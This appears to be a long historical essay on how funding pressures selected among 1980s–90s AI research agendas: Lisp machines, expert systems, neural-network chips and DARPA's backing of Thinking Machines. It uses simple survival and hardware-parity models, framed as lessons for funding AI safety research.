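# How commercial survival selected among AI research agendas, and what that suggests for safety research

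## How funding can select among research agendas

A research agenda is a line of work that a group pursues for years with shared methods and a shared goal. The agenda's payer is whoever pays for the salaries, equipment and computer time it needs, whether that is a customer, an investor, a government agency, a foundation or a parent company. In the 1980s and early 1990s, several agendas in artificial intelligence (AI) moved from universities into companies that tried to fund them through sales. These companies sold computers designed for the programming language Lisp, software that imitated human specialists, neural networks, and machines with thousands of processors. Most of the companies failed. Some of the ideas behind them disappeared from the market, some continued under other names, and neural networks became the basis of most of today's AI.

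AI companies now pay for much of the research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The record of earlier AI research is therefore relevant to the question of which lines of safety work will last when money runs short or priorities shift.

### The four technologies

Lisp is a programming language that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, designed in the late 1950s. It works on lists of symbols rather than mainly on numbers, and a Lisp program is itself such a list, so one program can build, inspect or change another. This suited researchers who wanted computers to reason by manipulating symbols, and Lisp became the main language of American AI. It ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s, so two companies that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors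 designed to run Lisp fast. These competed with general-purpose computers, whose prices fall fast because manufacturers sell them in volume for many uses.

An expert system makes decisions with if-then rules that its builders collect from human specialists. A rule for engine repair might be "if the engine turns over but does not start, and there is fuel, then check the spark plugs." A program called an inference engine links such rules, either forward from the facts to a conclusion or backward from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), by the historian Thomas Haigh, describes how Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then extracted its reasoning part as Emycin. Emycin was an expert-system shell, meaning software without the rules, to which customers could add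 their own. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the experts, drafted rules, ran test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules and asked the expert for a correction.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. During training, the software compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s sent images from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers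 remove that limit but make it harder to tell which weights caused an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a working solution, back-propagation, which starts from the error at the output and calculates, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed.

A parallel computer divides a job among several processors that work at the same time, and a massively parallel one uses hundreds or thousands. The speedup depends on how much of the job the processors can share. Under Amdahl's law, if n processors can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to run in sequence, the job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. If p is 95 percent, the job can't run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors are added. Buyers therefore often had to rewrite their programs before the hardware was of much use.

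### Variation, selection and retention

Evolutionary economics has terms for what happened to these agendas. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, counted a theory as evolutionary if it explains change over time by partly random variation, a mechanism that systematically eliminates some variants, and inertia that preserves what survives. In research, variation comes from groups starting agendas without knowing which will work. Selection occurs as some agendas keep getting money, people and equipment while others lose them. Retention means that an agenda's ideas, code or people carry on after its original funding ends.

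Richard Nelson had worked out the economic version with Sidney Winter, most famously in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their models, firms run on "routines", settled ways of producing, investing and looking for improvements. In each round, firms produce with the routines they have, and the market sets prices, which together with costs determine each firm's profit. Profitable firms expand and the others shrink. Each firm then searches for possible changes, with results that depend partly on luck, and may or may not adopt what it finds. A good technique spreads when the firm that uses it grows and when competitors copy it. Copying matters more for research, because an idea can go on spreading after the firm that paid for it has closed.

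None of the payers has to intend the result. A bank that buys a cheaper computer takes revenue away from Lisp machines even if it has no opinion on the future of Lisp. The economist Armen Alchian had made this point about firms earlier. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* recounts, he argued that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will survive a change without assuming that the firms understand their own costs and demand.

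Philosophers of science reached similar ideas in a different way. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the growth of knowledge as "blind variation and selective retention", a scheme that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* traces through his work from 1959 on. "Blind" means that the people who propose a theory cannot know beforehand how it will fare. Imre Lakatos described competition between whole research programmes, which the scientific community judges to be progressing or stuck. Nelson saw a gap in this account, because a programme may solve some puzzles well and others badly, so somebody has to decide which puzzles count. When programmes are selected through funding, the funder makes that decision.

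The comparison with biology is inexact in several ways. A firm can change its routines, whereas an animal keeps its genes for life, and firms have no natural size or lifespan. Researchers aim their variations at problems they think they can solve, and they pass on what they learn, which animals cannot do through their genes. The market is also only one possible selector. Nelson noted that professional judgement and politics largely determine what survives in defence and medicine. A defence agency was the main funder of American AI for decades.

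Survival doesn't prove merit either. If "fit" just means "still here", the theory explains nothing, so an account of selection has to name the criterion in advance, such as price or a sponsor's military needs. Nelson also reported that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and others thought species often die out because a catastrophe hits a whole cluster of them, not because they lose a contest. A sudden loss of faith in AI could likewise end sound agendas along with weak ones. Selection can also use up the variety it works on. For a similar reason, Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp argue for keeping several traditions alive at once in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), which follows AI as a web of research threads that mutate, recombine and sometimes fade.

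### Companies, products, techniques and agendas

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, used terms from the philosopher David Hull to distinguish habits and routines, which get copied, from the firm that carries them, which succeeds or fails in its environment. The firm's success or failure affects whether its habits and routines survive, but doesn't fully determine it.

For AI it pays to separate four things. Teknowledge was a company. Its main product was, in the words of the analyst who wrote Software Memories' *AI memories*, more or less a commercial Emycin. The technique inside was the chaining of if-then rules. The agenda was the attempt by Feigenbaum and others to capture specialists' judgement in such rules. A company can fail through bad management while its technique works perfectly well, and a technique can succeed in some dull application long after researchers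 have given up the agenda that produced it. Taking only the company and the agenda, there are four possible outcomes:

- **Both survive.** Cyc, an attempt begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge for computers, moved in 1994 from a collapsing industrial consortium to a private company. That company kept developing and licensing it, and Haigh put its size at 30 million rules.
- **The company survives and drops the agenda.** IntelliCorp, another expert-system firm, turned to object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software, which the analyst at Software Memories thought suited its product better anyway.
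- **The company fails and the agenda survives.** Thinking Machines, which made massively parallel computers, went bankrupt in 1994, but parallel computing did not end with it.
- **Both fail.** Symbolics collapsed, and the commercial effort to design processors for Lisp died out too.

The label depends on how broadly one draws the agenda. Lisp machines are gone, but programmers still use Lisp.

### The survival condition

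A little algebra shows how a company and its agenda can come apart. Let S be a company's monthly sales and m its margin, the fraction of sales left after the direct cost of what it sold. Let F be regular outside money, such as a government contract, and E all other monthly spending, research included. The company can carry on indefinitely if

m × S + F ≥ E.

If the left side is smaller, the company loses L = E − m × S − F every month. With cash C in the bank, its runway (the time until the money runs out) is C / L months. A one-off investment raises C, which lengthens the runway but doesn't help the company meet the condition. A university group with no sales depends entirely on F.

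A hypothetical maker of AI workstations sells $600,000 worth a month at a margin of 70 percent, which leaves $420,000 after the cost of building them. A government contract adds $180,000 a month and other spending is $1 million, so the company loses $400,000 a month. Its $4.8 million in the bank will last a year. If the contract ends, the monthly loss rises to $580,000 and the money lasts a little over eight months. If the contract continues but cheaper rivals force the company to cut its prices by a third, with unit sales and building costs unchanged, the contribution from sales falls by nearly half, to $220,000. The monthly loss is then $600,000, and the money lasts eight months.

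If $400,000 of the spending in the original figures pays for the research group whose ideas started the company, closing that group would balance the books immediately. The company would survive, but the group's research agenda would lose its funding.

Commercial pressures affect different terms of the condition. Falling prices for general-purpose computers reduce S and m. Dependence on one sponsor makes F all or nothing, and keeping a product current raises E. Sales also depend on whether buyers can measure how much they gain from the product, as card issuers could when they used neural networks from the company HNC to detect fraud.

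### Who paid, from the 1950s to the 1980s boom

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that launched AI under that name. After that, most of the money came from the military, as Haigh describes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began their joint work at RAND, a non-profit that served the US Air Force, and the Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptrons. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review or promised deliverables. Civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health and NASA gave smaller sums and, according to the National Academies, backed AI that served their own missions.

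AI researchers needed large, expensive computers and for decades produced nothing with clear commercial potential, so few funders would have paid for their work. Haigh concludes that the field's health depended on persuading a handful of rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

Government funders set stricter terms for AI research in the 1970s. In 1973 Congress passed a law that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field the same year, and cuts followed. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) dated the decline in DARPA's AI funding to the late 1970s. Phillips also noted that the agency had moved from backing people and institutions to backing specific projects. Researchers began to look to industry for funding.

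Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a collapse of faith and funding. Haigh argues that it did not happen. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American society for computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, while the society's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. These figures measure interest rather than grants, and Haigh offers them as a first step. They are compatible with real hardship at the famous laboratories, because one funder cut back at a few sites while the field spread through many universities that had never received much of its money.

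The boom that followed drew on both public and private funds. Japan launched its Fifth Generation Project to build intelligent computers, and Feigenbaum successfully presented it as a threat to American industry. Britain responded with the Alvey programme. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Investors backed start-ups, and one founder, Peter Hart, remembered about one new expert-system company appearing each week.

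At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he said some people called the "AI Winter", in which autonomous vehicles failed, start-ups went under and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. By Haigh's account, roughly this had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards numerical supercomputing. Customers who bought expert systems to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to use them. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and did not bottom out until around 1999. Haigh regards this as the real winter, though mainly an American and British one, since AI funding in South Korea rose over part of the same period.

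Writers disagree about what buyers were rejecting. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which keeps the older count and calls this the second winter, blames specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Haigh puts more weight on customers' lack of skills. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a disputed idea, with prototypes built at universities and products sold by start-ups, but companies such as Oracle grew rich on them.

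### Survivor bias

This history is a biased sample for drawing lessons about funding, because agendas that died early left few products, former students or memoirs. Haigh points out that people from the elite laboratories gave the keynote talks and shaped the field's memory, which may be why a slowdown at a few sites is remembered as a winter for the whole field. Textbooks also left gaps in the record. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences in her 1983 textbook. In 1994 the professor of AI at Manchester told Haigh, then a student, that neural nets were the most recent of the field's few successes, though the Perceptron was by then some 35 years old.

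Renaming also hides survivors. Programmers in the 1990s kept encoding rules but called them "business logic", so a search for surviving expert systems would miss them. Phillips relied heavily on news reports, press releases and interviews, which favours firms that made news, and she picked the 1980s partly because so many companies had failed. Her sample may therefore overrepresent conspicuous failures, the opposite of the bias towards success in histories of deep learning.

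Later success also makes early funding decisions look better. The Navy's decision to fund the Perceptron would have seemed wasteful in 1975, though it seems far-sighted now. If funders kept twenty unpromising agendas alive through lean years and one of them grew into modern AI, the histories will be about that one. Judging whether such patience is worthwhile would require counting the other nineteen, which are the least documented.

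## Specialised AI computers against cheaper general-purpose ones

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shared a PDP-10, a large computer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that gave each user a slice of processor time in turn. Dan Weinreb recalled in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen people worked on one machine with two megabytes of memory. More memory was hardly affordable, since a megabyte cost roughly $80,000 to $170,000 at the one or two cents a bit that Phillips gave for the mid-1970s.

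Two members of the laboratory, Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight, wanted a single-user computer that would run Lisp fast. Greenblatt set out the project in *The LISP Machine* (1974), a working paper funded by ARPA. Knight's 1979 master's thesis gave three reasons for the project. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explained those reasons with examples.

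One reason was that the PDP-10 had too few memory addresses. Lisp stores a list as a chain of nodes, each holding a pointer to an item and a pointer to the next node. The PDP-10 packed both pointers into a 36-bit word. That left 18 bits for each, so a program could reach only 2^18 = 262,144 words, a little over a megabyte. In a second paper with the same title, Greenblatt (1975) asked for room for programs of several million words.

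Time-sharing also ruled out the programming tools that Knight wanted. These would warn a programmer which other procedures a change might affect, and let the programmer stop a running program, alter it and resume it. Knight's thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*, explains that time-sharing assumes most users do nothing most of the time. But these tools would have kept the processor working for every user. According to the laboratory's *LISP Machine Progress Report*, on a single-user machine nobody else's program can take over the memory while the user stops to think.

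Knight's last complaint was that Lisp programs were long and slow when translated for the PDP-10. A short factorial function took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, compared with 10 instructions and 160 bits on the machine Knight built.

Part of the gain came from "tags". A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, so the computer has to check a value's type before using it. Ordinary computers needed extra instructions for these checks. In the early MIT design, each 32-bit word had a 4-bit tag that recorded the type of the data in the other 28 bits, and the hardware could check it in almost no extra time. The designers also put common Lisp operations into microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside the processor. Lisp programmers also got large memories, windows and a mouse when most computer users had text terminals.

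### Selling the machines

MIT built about 25 machines for itself after the first few. By 1980 Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox were asking for them too, but MIT did not want to become a manufacturer. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), which he hoped to run without outside investors. Weinreb wrote that most of the others thought this was unrealistic for a hardware company and doubted that Greenblatt could manage one. They founded Symbolics instead.

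LMI built its machines by hand, initially sold them for about $100,000 each, and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Symbolics took venture capital early, re-engineered the MIT design and then developed its own model, the 3600. It made one or two thousand 3600s and went public in November 1984. Phillips found that many corporate customers bought the machines because of excitement over AI and didn't know what to do with them.

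Larger companies then entered the market. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, lost patience with LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed its design and brought out the Explorer. Texas Instruments won an order for 400 machines from another MIT laboratory at prices that neither small company could match. Xerox sold machines of its own design at the bottom of the market, for $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985.

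Phillips valued the 1986 market for dedicated Lisp machines at $200 million. Four makers had 92 percent of it, and all four had failed or left the business by early 1993.

| Maker | Share in 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Discontinued the Explorer in early 1991 |
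| Xerox | 9% | Moved the business into a new company in 1988 and closed it in 1989 |

Phillips warned that figures for the AI industry varied widely between publications, but this one is close to Symbolics' reported revenue. A 58 percent share would be $116 million, and Graylin and colleagues reported revenue of $114.2 million for the 1986 financial year. Product revenue fell from $101.6 million that year to $55.6 million two years later. Revenue from training, consulting and other services doubled over the same period to $25.5 million, far too little to make up for the fall.

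### How long an advantage lasts

Suppose that a special machine does k times as much of its chosen work per dollar as an ordinary one on the day it goes on sale. Its maker improves that figure at a rate s each year, and the makers of ordinary machines improve theirs at a faster rate g. After t years the special machine delivers k(1 + s)^t for every dollar and the ordinary one (1 + g)^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the time to parity:

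t = ln k / ln((1 + g)/(1 + s))

If, for example, k = 4, g = 50 percent and s = 20 percent, then t = ln 4 / ln 1.25, or about 6.2 years. Doubling the starting advantage to 8 would add only about three years, because t depends on the logarithm of k. Ordinary machines would reach parity after 3.4 years if the specialised maker stopped improving its machine, and never if it matched the ordinary makers' rate of improvement.

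Small makers could rarely match it, largely because they had fewer machines over which to spread the cost of designing a processor. If a design costs $10 million (again an invented figure), each of 2,000 Lisp machines has to contribute $5,000, while each of a million ordinary computers has to contribute only $10. The company with the larger market can also afford to redesign more often. P. T. Withington, then at Symbolics, accepted in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that the small market kept the company's products a few generations behind the chips in ordinary computers. Makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun Microsystems, didn't have to fund all that work themselves. Weinreb pointed out that they could buy ever faster and cheaper processors from companies like Intel and Motorola.

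Symbolics cut its prices quickly. Phillips reported a fall from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. For an unchanged machine, that would improve performance per dollar by about 23 percent a year. But the two prices may not be for comparable models, because Graylin and colleagues listed the 3600 series at $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988. A Sun workstation that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 that year. The price cuts also reduced the margin that paid for the next design, and Symbolics, unlike Texas Instruments, could not afford to lose money on its Lisp machines for years.

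Many customers had reason to leave Lisp machines before general-purpose computers matched them. Weinreb distinguished people who wrote software on Lisp machines from people who only wanted to run a finished program. The developers needed a few excellent machines, while the users might need one on every desk, often to run other software as well. Many programs were becoming available for Unix, an operating system that worked on many makes of workstation, and Symbolics machines couldn't run them. Symbolics knew that it needed customers who only ran finished programs, but only one outside firm, the design-software company ICAD, ever built a major product that depended on its machines.

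New techniques for translating Lisp into ordinary machine instructions also reduced k. Weinreb judged the results "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". He added that people at Symbolics were slow to admit it, because anyone who questioned the need for special hardware seemed disloyal.

### Was it bad management?

Phillips and the MIT students both gave management a large share of the blame, and had plenty of evidence. Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987. Its engineers designed their own monitors, took up laser printing and wrote every part of the software. When Graylin and colleagues asked former employees what the company's goal had been, almost everyone gave a different answer. In 1986, the year its product sales peaked, Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles that it could later neither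 fill nor sublet. In early 1988 the president and the chairman resigned after a long fight over strategy.

The company's engineers were near Boston and its factory was near Los Angeles. Phillips thought this arrangement worked remarkably well, but Graylin and colleagues counted it among the company's mistakes. Weinreb, who praised both studies, agreed with Graylin and colleagues on this point. He rejected their claim that nobody had thought about a market beyond researchers, saying that the company had talked about resellers constantly but failed to win them.

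Poor management and falling prices are linked explanations, because delay reduces a technical lead. The 3600 came out about a year late, and the next generation about two years late. Suppose that the machine with k = 4 ships two years late and unimproved. By then, ordinary computers are 2.25 times better per dollar, so its advantage at launch is only 1.8, and it reaches parity 2.6 years later instead of 6.2. Cost-cutting also did damage. Under pressure from its investors, Symbolics dropped a project to run finished Lisp programs on Intel's 386 processor, which might have given it a place in the market for cheap computers.

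The fate of the other makers suggests that better managers could have delayed the end of the Lisp machine but probably not prevented it. Texas Instruments had money, factories and experienced managers, and Xerox sold at a fraction of Symbolics's prices, but both gave up before Symbolics did. Knight, a co-founder of Symbolics, told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled even with better management and marketing. But four companies are a small sample, and they were all also losing customers because DARPA was cutting its AI spending in the late 1980s and businesses were losing faith in expert systems, which had been a main reason for buying a Lisp machine. We can't tell from the record how much longer the machines would have lasted if demand for AI had held up.

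Managers had more influence over whether the company survived in some other form. In 1986, a group that had written industrial control software at LMI left to found Gensym. When Phillips wrote, Gensym had more than 250 employees and $35 million in annual revenue. Symbolics did not turn fully to software until 1993, according to Graylin and colleagues, although customers had for years been asking for its software without the hardware.

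Withington defended the Lisp machine eighteen months before his employer, Symbolics, went bankrupt. He argued that the market was inherently small and that its companies had done surprisingly well, given how many start-ups fail. They had paid for a good deal of computer science research, and he doubted that some technologies by then common on ordinary workstations would have come so far without them. But he had a product to defend, and Symbolics had already shrunk to about a sixth of its peak size.

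He also said that even companies selling Lisp for the latest general-purpose workstations admitted that Lisp machines still equalled or beat those workstations on Lisp tests. If so, customers had not waited for parity in speed. They could get acceptable Lisp on a computer that cost less and did other things too.

### Neural-network chips

Neural networks also seemed to need special hardware in the late 1980s. Training one with back-propagation could take days, and nearly all the work was multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A chip that did many of these multiplications at once could make training far faster. Companies and universities in the United States, Europe and Japan built dozens of designs. Reetuparna Das listed many of them in a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

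Intel announced the Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network (ETANN) in 1989. The chip had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights, stored as electric charge in the same kind of cells that Intel used for flash memory. It represented inputs as voltages and added currents together on its wires, which let it process more than 2 billion connections a second. Few people found a use for it. According to the Computer History Museum, at least one military project tried it in a missile seeker. The columnist John C. Dvorak visited the developers and wrote that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing", in a report that appears in The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*. The chip was also awkward to train, and changes in temperature and voltage disrupted its calculations.

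Intel worked with Nestor, a neural-network company in Rhode Island, on its next attempt. Nestor's *Development of Genuine Neural Network Prototype Chip* (1991), a progress report to the sponsors, records a DARPA contract of $1,199,981 that ran from January 1990 to April 1992. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported another $400,000 from the Office of Naval Research. The resulting digital chip, the Ni1000, stored up to 1,024 example patterns and classified a new input by measuring its distance from each of them. The Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995) gives an expected speed of 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters a second, compared with about 30 for a scanner with a fast version of Intel's 486 processor.

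By then Intel had decided to leave neural networks. Tech Monitor reported that Intel gave Nestor sole rights to the Ni1000 and agreed only to keep making the chips, which Nestor planned to sell for $500 to $1,000 each. Nestor had never made a profit in 19 years of work on neural networks and now had to raise several million dollars to market the chip.

Adaptive Solutions, a start-up in Oregon, wanted its chip to run more than one family of algorithms. The chip, called CNAPS, used 64 small processors that all carried out the same instruction on different data, and customers could program it for image processing as well as neural networks. To keep the processors small and cheap, the designers gave each one only 4 kilobytes of memory and simple 16-bit arithmetic. They put 80 on every chip so that 64 would still work if up to 16 were faulty. According to Tech Monitor, Inova, which was to manufacture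 the chip, went out of business before the launch, and Adaptive Solutions hired the four people who had been working on it. The first system shipped in December 1991. Tech Monitor reported that the company promised in its publicity to make neural networks learn 1,000 times faster.

Dan Hammerstrom, who had founded Adaptive Solutions and designed CNAPS, explained in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* (2007) why such speed was less useful than it seemed. In most products, he wrote, the neural network did only part of the job, so Amdahl's law limited the gain. The rest of the program still had to fetch the data, clean it up and act on the result. In his speech-recognition example, a chip that runs 20 percent of the work 1,000 times faster makes the whole program only 1.25 times as fast. A more flexible chip that runs 80 percent of the work 20 times faster makes the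 whole program more than four times as fast.

These overall speedups can stand in for k in the parity formula, if the chip adds nothing to the price of the computer. With the same illustrative rates as before, the results are:

| Share of the work on the chip | Speedup of that share | Speedup of the whole program | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 31 |
| 80% | 20 times | 4.2 times | 6.4 |
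| 20% | 1,000 times | 1.25 times | 1 |

Real chips added to the computer's price, so the true periods of advantage were shorter. A board that made a whole program 25 percent faster but raised the cost of the computer by 30 percent would have no advantage per dollar even when new.

CNAPS found some customers. One of its best-selling products was a card that sped up the image editor Adobe Photoshop, a use unrelated to neural networks. But desktop processors were doubling in performance every 18 to 24 months. By 1996 Intel was about to add MMX, a set of instructions that let an ordinary processor perform the same operation on several numbers at once, as CNAPS did on a larger scale. Hammerstrom wrote that "people stopped buying", and that everyone at the company had expected this to happen, but not nearly so soon.

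### What the two failures have in common

Lisp machines and neural-network chips were built for opposing theories of intelligence: Lisp machines for reasoning with written rules, and neural-network chips for learning from examples. Both were fast and ingenious, but both lost their customers to ordinary computers within about a decade. Falling prices for ordinary computers hurt any specialised machine that sold in small numbers, so these failures are little evidence of which theory was better.

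The two cases aren't fully independent. Both industries relied on American buyers, and DARPA funded both. The neural chips had a weakness that Lisp machines did not share, since a Lisp machine was a complete computer and could run nearly all of its owner's Lisp program. Still, the Lisp machine industry failed in the late 1980s and the neural chip industry in the mid-1990s, with different products and mostly different companies.

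Cheap general-purpose computers took sales from the makers of specialised AI hardware, but they also let researchers working with Lisp or neural networks carry on at lower cost. A laboratory that couldn't afford a $100,000 Lisp machine could run Lisp on a workstation. Hammerstrom noted that the neural networks of the 1990s didn't work well at very large sizes, so ordinary chips were usually fast enough for them.

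### The hardware lottery

Computers can still favour one line of research over another. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them may look like a failure for decades. Hooker's examples from the early history of computing include neural networks, which went a long time without suitable machines. She also treats Lisp as a case where software played a similar role.

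The Lisp machine fits the hardware half of this argument poorly. Its designers built better computers than the ones they had, and for some years Lisp machines were the best personal computers on the market. After they disappeared, ordinary processors still ran Lisp acceptably, so hardware alone can't explain why Lisp lost ground. The software half fits better. Companies had their data and programs in other languages, and few of their programmers knew Lisp. Each customer who chose Unix also gave the next one another reason to choose it, and more Unix programs came out every year.

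Nestor's tests for the Ni1000 are direct evidence that hardware determined which neural-network experiments people ran. Nestor needed to find out how precise the Ni1000's arithmetic had to be, and it had 366 sonar signals, about 30,000 handwritten digits and more than 300,000 credit-card transactions to test with. On its Sun workstation, one training run took less than ten minutes with the sonar signals, about a day with the digits and far longer with the card data. A proper test needed many runs, so Nestor did its complete analysis only on the sonar signals, about a thousandth of its examples.

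Hammerstrom's remark about scaling is evidence on the other side, because faster chips would not have helped much if the networks of the day didn't improve with size. But researchers could hardly learn how to make large networks work while they could train only small ones. It is hard to tell whether the hardware or the networks themselves held the field back more, because faster computers and much larger datasets became available over the same years.

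Neural networks eventually ran on hardware developed for computer games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to apply the same few multiplications and additions to the corners of every shape and the colour of every pixel, dozens of times a second. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor does thousands of them in parallel. A layer of a neural network needs the same sort of arithmetic. Graphics processors were specialised chips too, but millions of people bought them to play games, so their makers could afford a new design every year or two. In the parity formula, s was at least as high as g, so ordinary processors never caught up.

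Hammerstrom observed in 2007 that graphics chips had survived where neural chips had not. He credited their high volume, the difficulty of processing graphics and the amount of software that already depended on them. He did not foresee how useful they would be for neural networks. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general programs for its graphics processors in a version of C. For a few hundred dollars, researchers could now buy a chip that gamers had paid to develop. Researchers used two such cards to train the network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. By then the networks were large enough that multiplying and adding took up most of the running time, so Amdahl's law no longer cancelled the gain from doing those operations faster.

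The neural chips of the 1990s offered the same kind of arithmetic as graphics processors, but too few customers wanted neural networks for the makers to recover their costs. Games companies and their customers had no interest in the theory of intelligence, but they paid for years of improvements to graphics processors before AI researchers had much use for them.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues against Hooker that the successful methods are not arbitrary. On this view, brains and machines share some general principles of intelligence, and engineers adapt them to whatever hardware they have. The essay notes that almost all research before 2012 ran on ordinary processors, and that the methods took off only when hardware that suited them well enough appeared. This is partly compatible with Hooker's hardware lottery. Graphics processors affected when neural networks succeeded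 and which kinds did best, though they could not have made a worthless method work.

Researchers can also try to influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for computers that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. The MIT group built the computers itself. That gave Lisp programmers several excellent years, but it tied the work to companies that needed to sell a new machine every few years to survive. Only writing software in advance is less risky, but researchers who do so still depend on someone else to pay for the chips.

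The problem has returned in a different form because manufacturers now design chips for neural networks. A second article on the SIGARCH blog describes current chips as exceptionally good at the large matrix multiplications that today's commercial networks need. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this specialisation could lock the field into transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Its example of an alternative is text diffusion, which generates a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. This method might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

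## Thinking Machines and dependence on one government sponsor

Symbolics and the makers of neural-network chips had to find customers for their machines. Thinking Machines, founded in Massachusetts in 1983, had more help, because for most of its first eight years DARPA paid it to develop massively parallel computers, bought some of them and subsidised other laboratories that wanted one. The company could therefore build a computer that few customers had asked for. But DARPA also influenced the design, and its goals changed before the company had met the first of them.

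### A computer for reasoning

Danny Hillis proposed the Connection Machine in 1981, as a graduate student in MIT's AI laboratory. An ordinary computer then had one processor and a separate memory, and spent much of its time moving data between them. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of DARPA's AI and computing programme, Hillis wanted to divide the memory into many thousands of small pieces and give each piece its own very simple processor.

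Hillis wanted the machine to search semantic networks, which store knowledge as a web of linked concepts, so "canary" might link to "bird" and "bird" to "wings". An ordinary computer searches the web one link at a time, but a machine with a processor for each concept could search all the concepts at once. A Lisp machine would run the main program and broadcast each instruction to the processors, which would all carry it out at once on their own data.

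DARPA began paying for a prototype in late 1981, through the MIT laboratory. In 1983 it provided $250,000, far too little for the 128,000 processors that Hillis had promised. Hillis and his mentor, Marvin Minsky, set up a company with Sheryl Handler, who ran a consulting firm and became its president. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), an article in the business magazine Inc., reported that William Paley, the founder of the television network CBS, and other investors put in $16 million, although the company had no business plan. According to Roland and Shiman, the company used its first large DARPA contract as a recommendation when it raised this money.

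### What DARPA wanted

The contract came from the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), called for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the initiative was to last ten years and cost a billion dollars. It had three military showpieces: an assistant for fighter pilots, software for managing battles and a vehicle that drove itself.

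DARPA's managers disagreed about the purpose of the showpieces. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build a "technology base" of components, methods and trained people useful for many purposes. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought this phrase meant little to outsiders. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper believed DARPA had to promise specific applications to get a bigger computing budget. DARPA therefore told Congress about intelligent weapons, although some of the people spending the money cared more about the underlying technology.

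Kahn estimated that intelligent software would need computers about a thousand times more powerful than those of the day. He doubted that machines with one fast processor could improve that much, because they were already hard to cool. So he turned to parallel computers and put Stephen Squires in charge of that work.

Squires had studied DARPA's earlier attempt, the ILLIAC IV, which cost $31 million instead of the expected $8 million and ran at a twentieth of the planned speed. He blamed the number of untried parts. His rule, which he called "gray coding", was that each new project should rely on as few new technologies as possible, preferably one, so that engineers could trace any fault to its cause. The Connection Machine fit this rule well because the arrangement of its processors was new, but the chips themselves were simple and slow.

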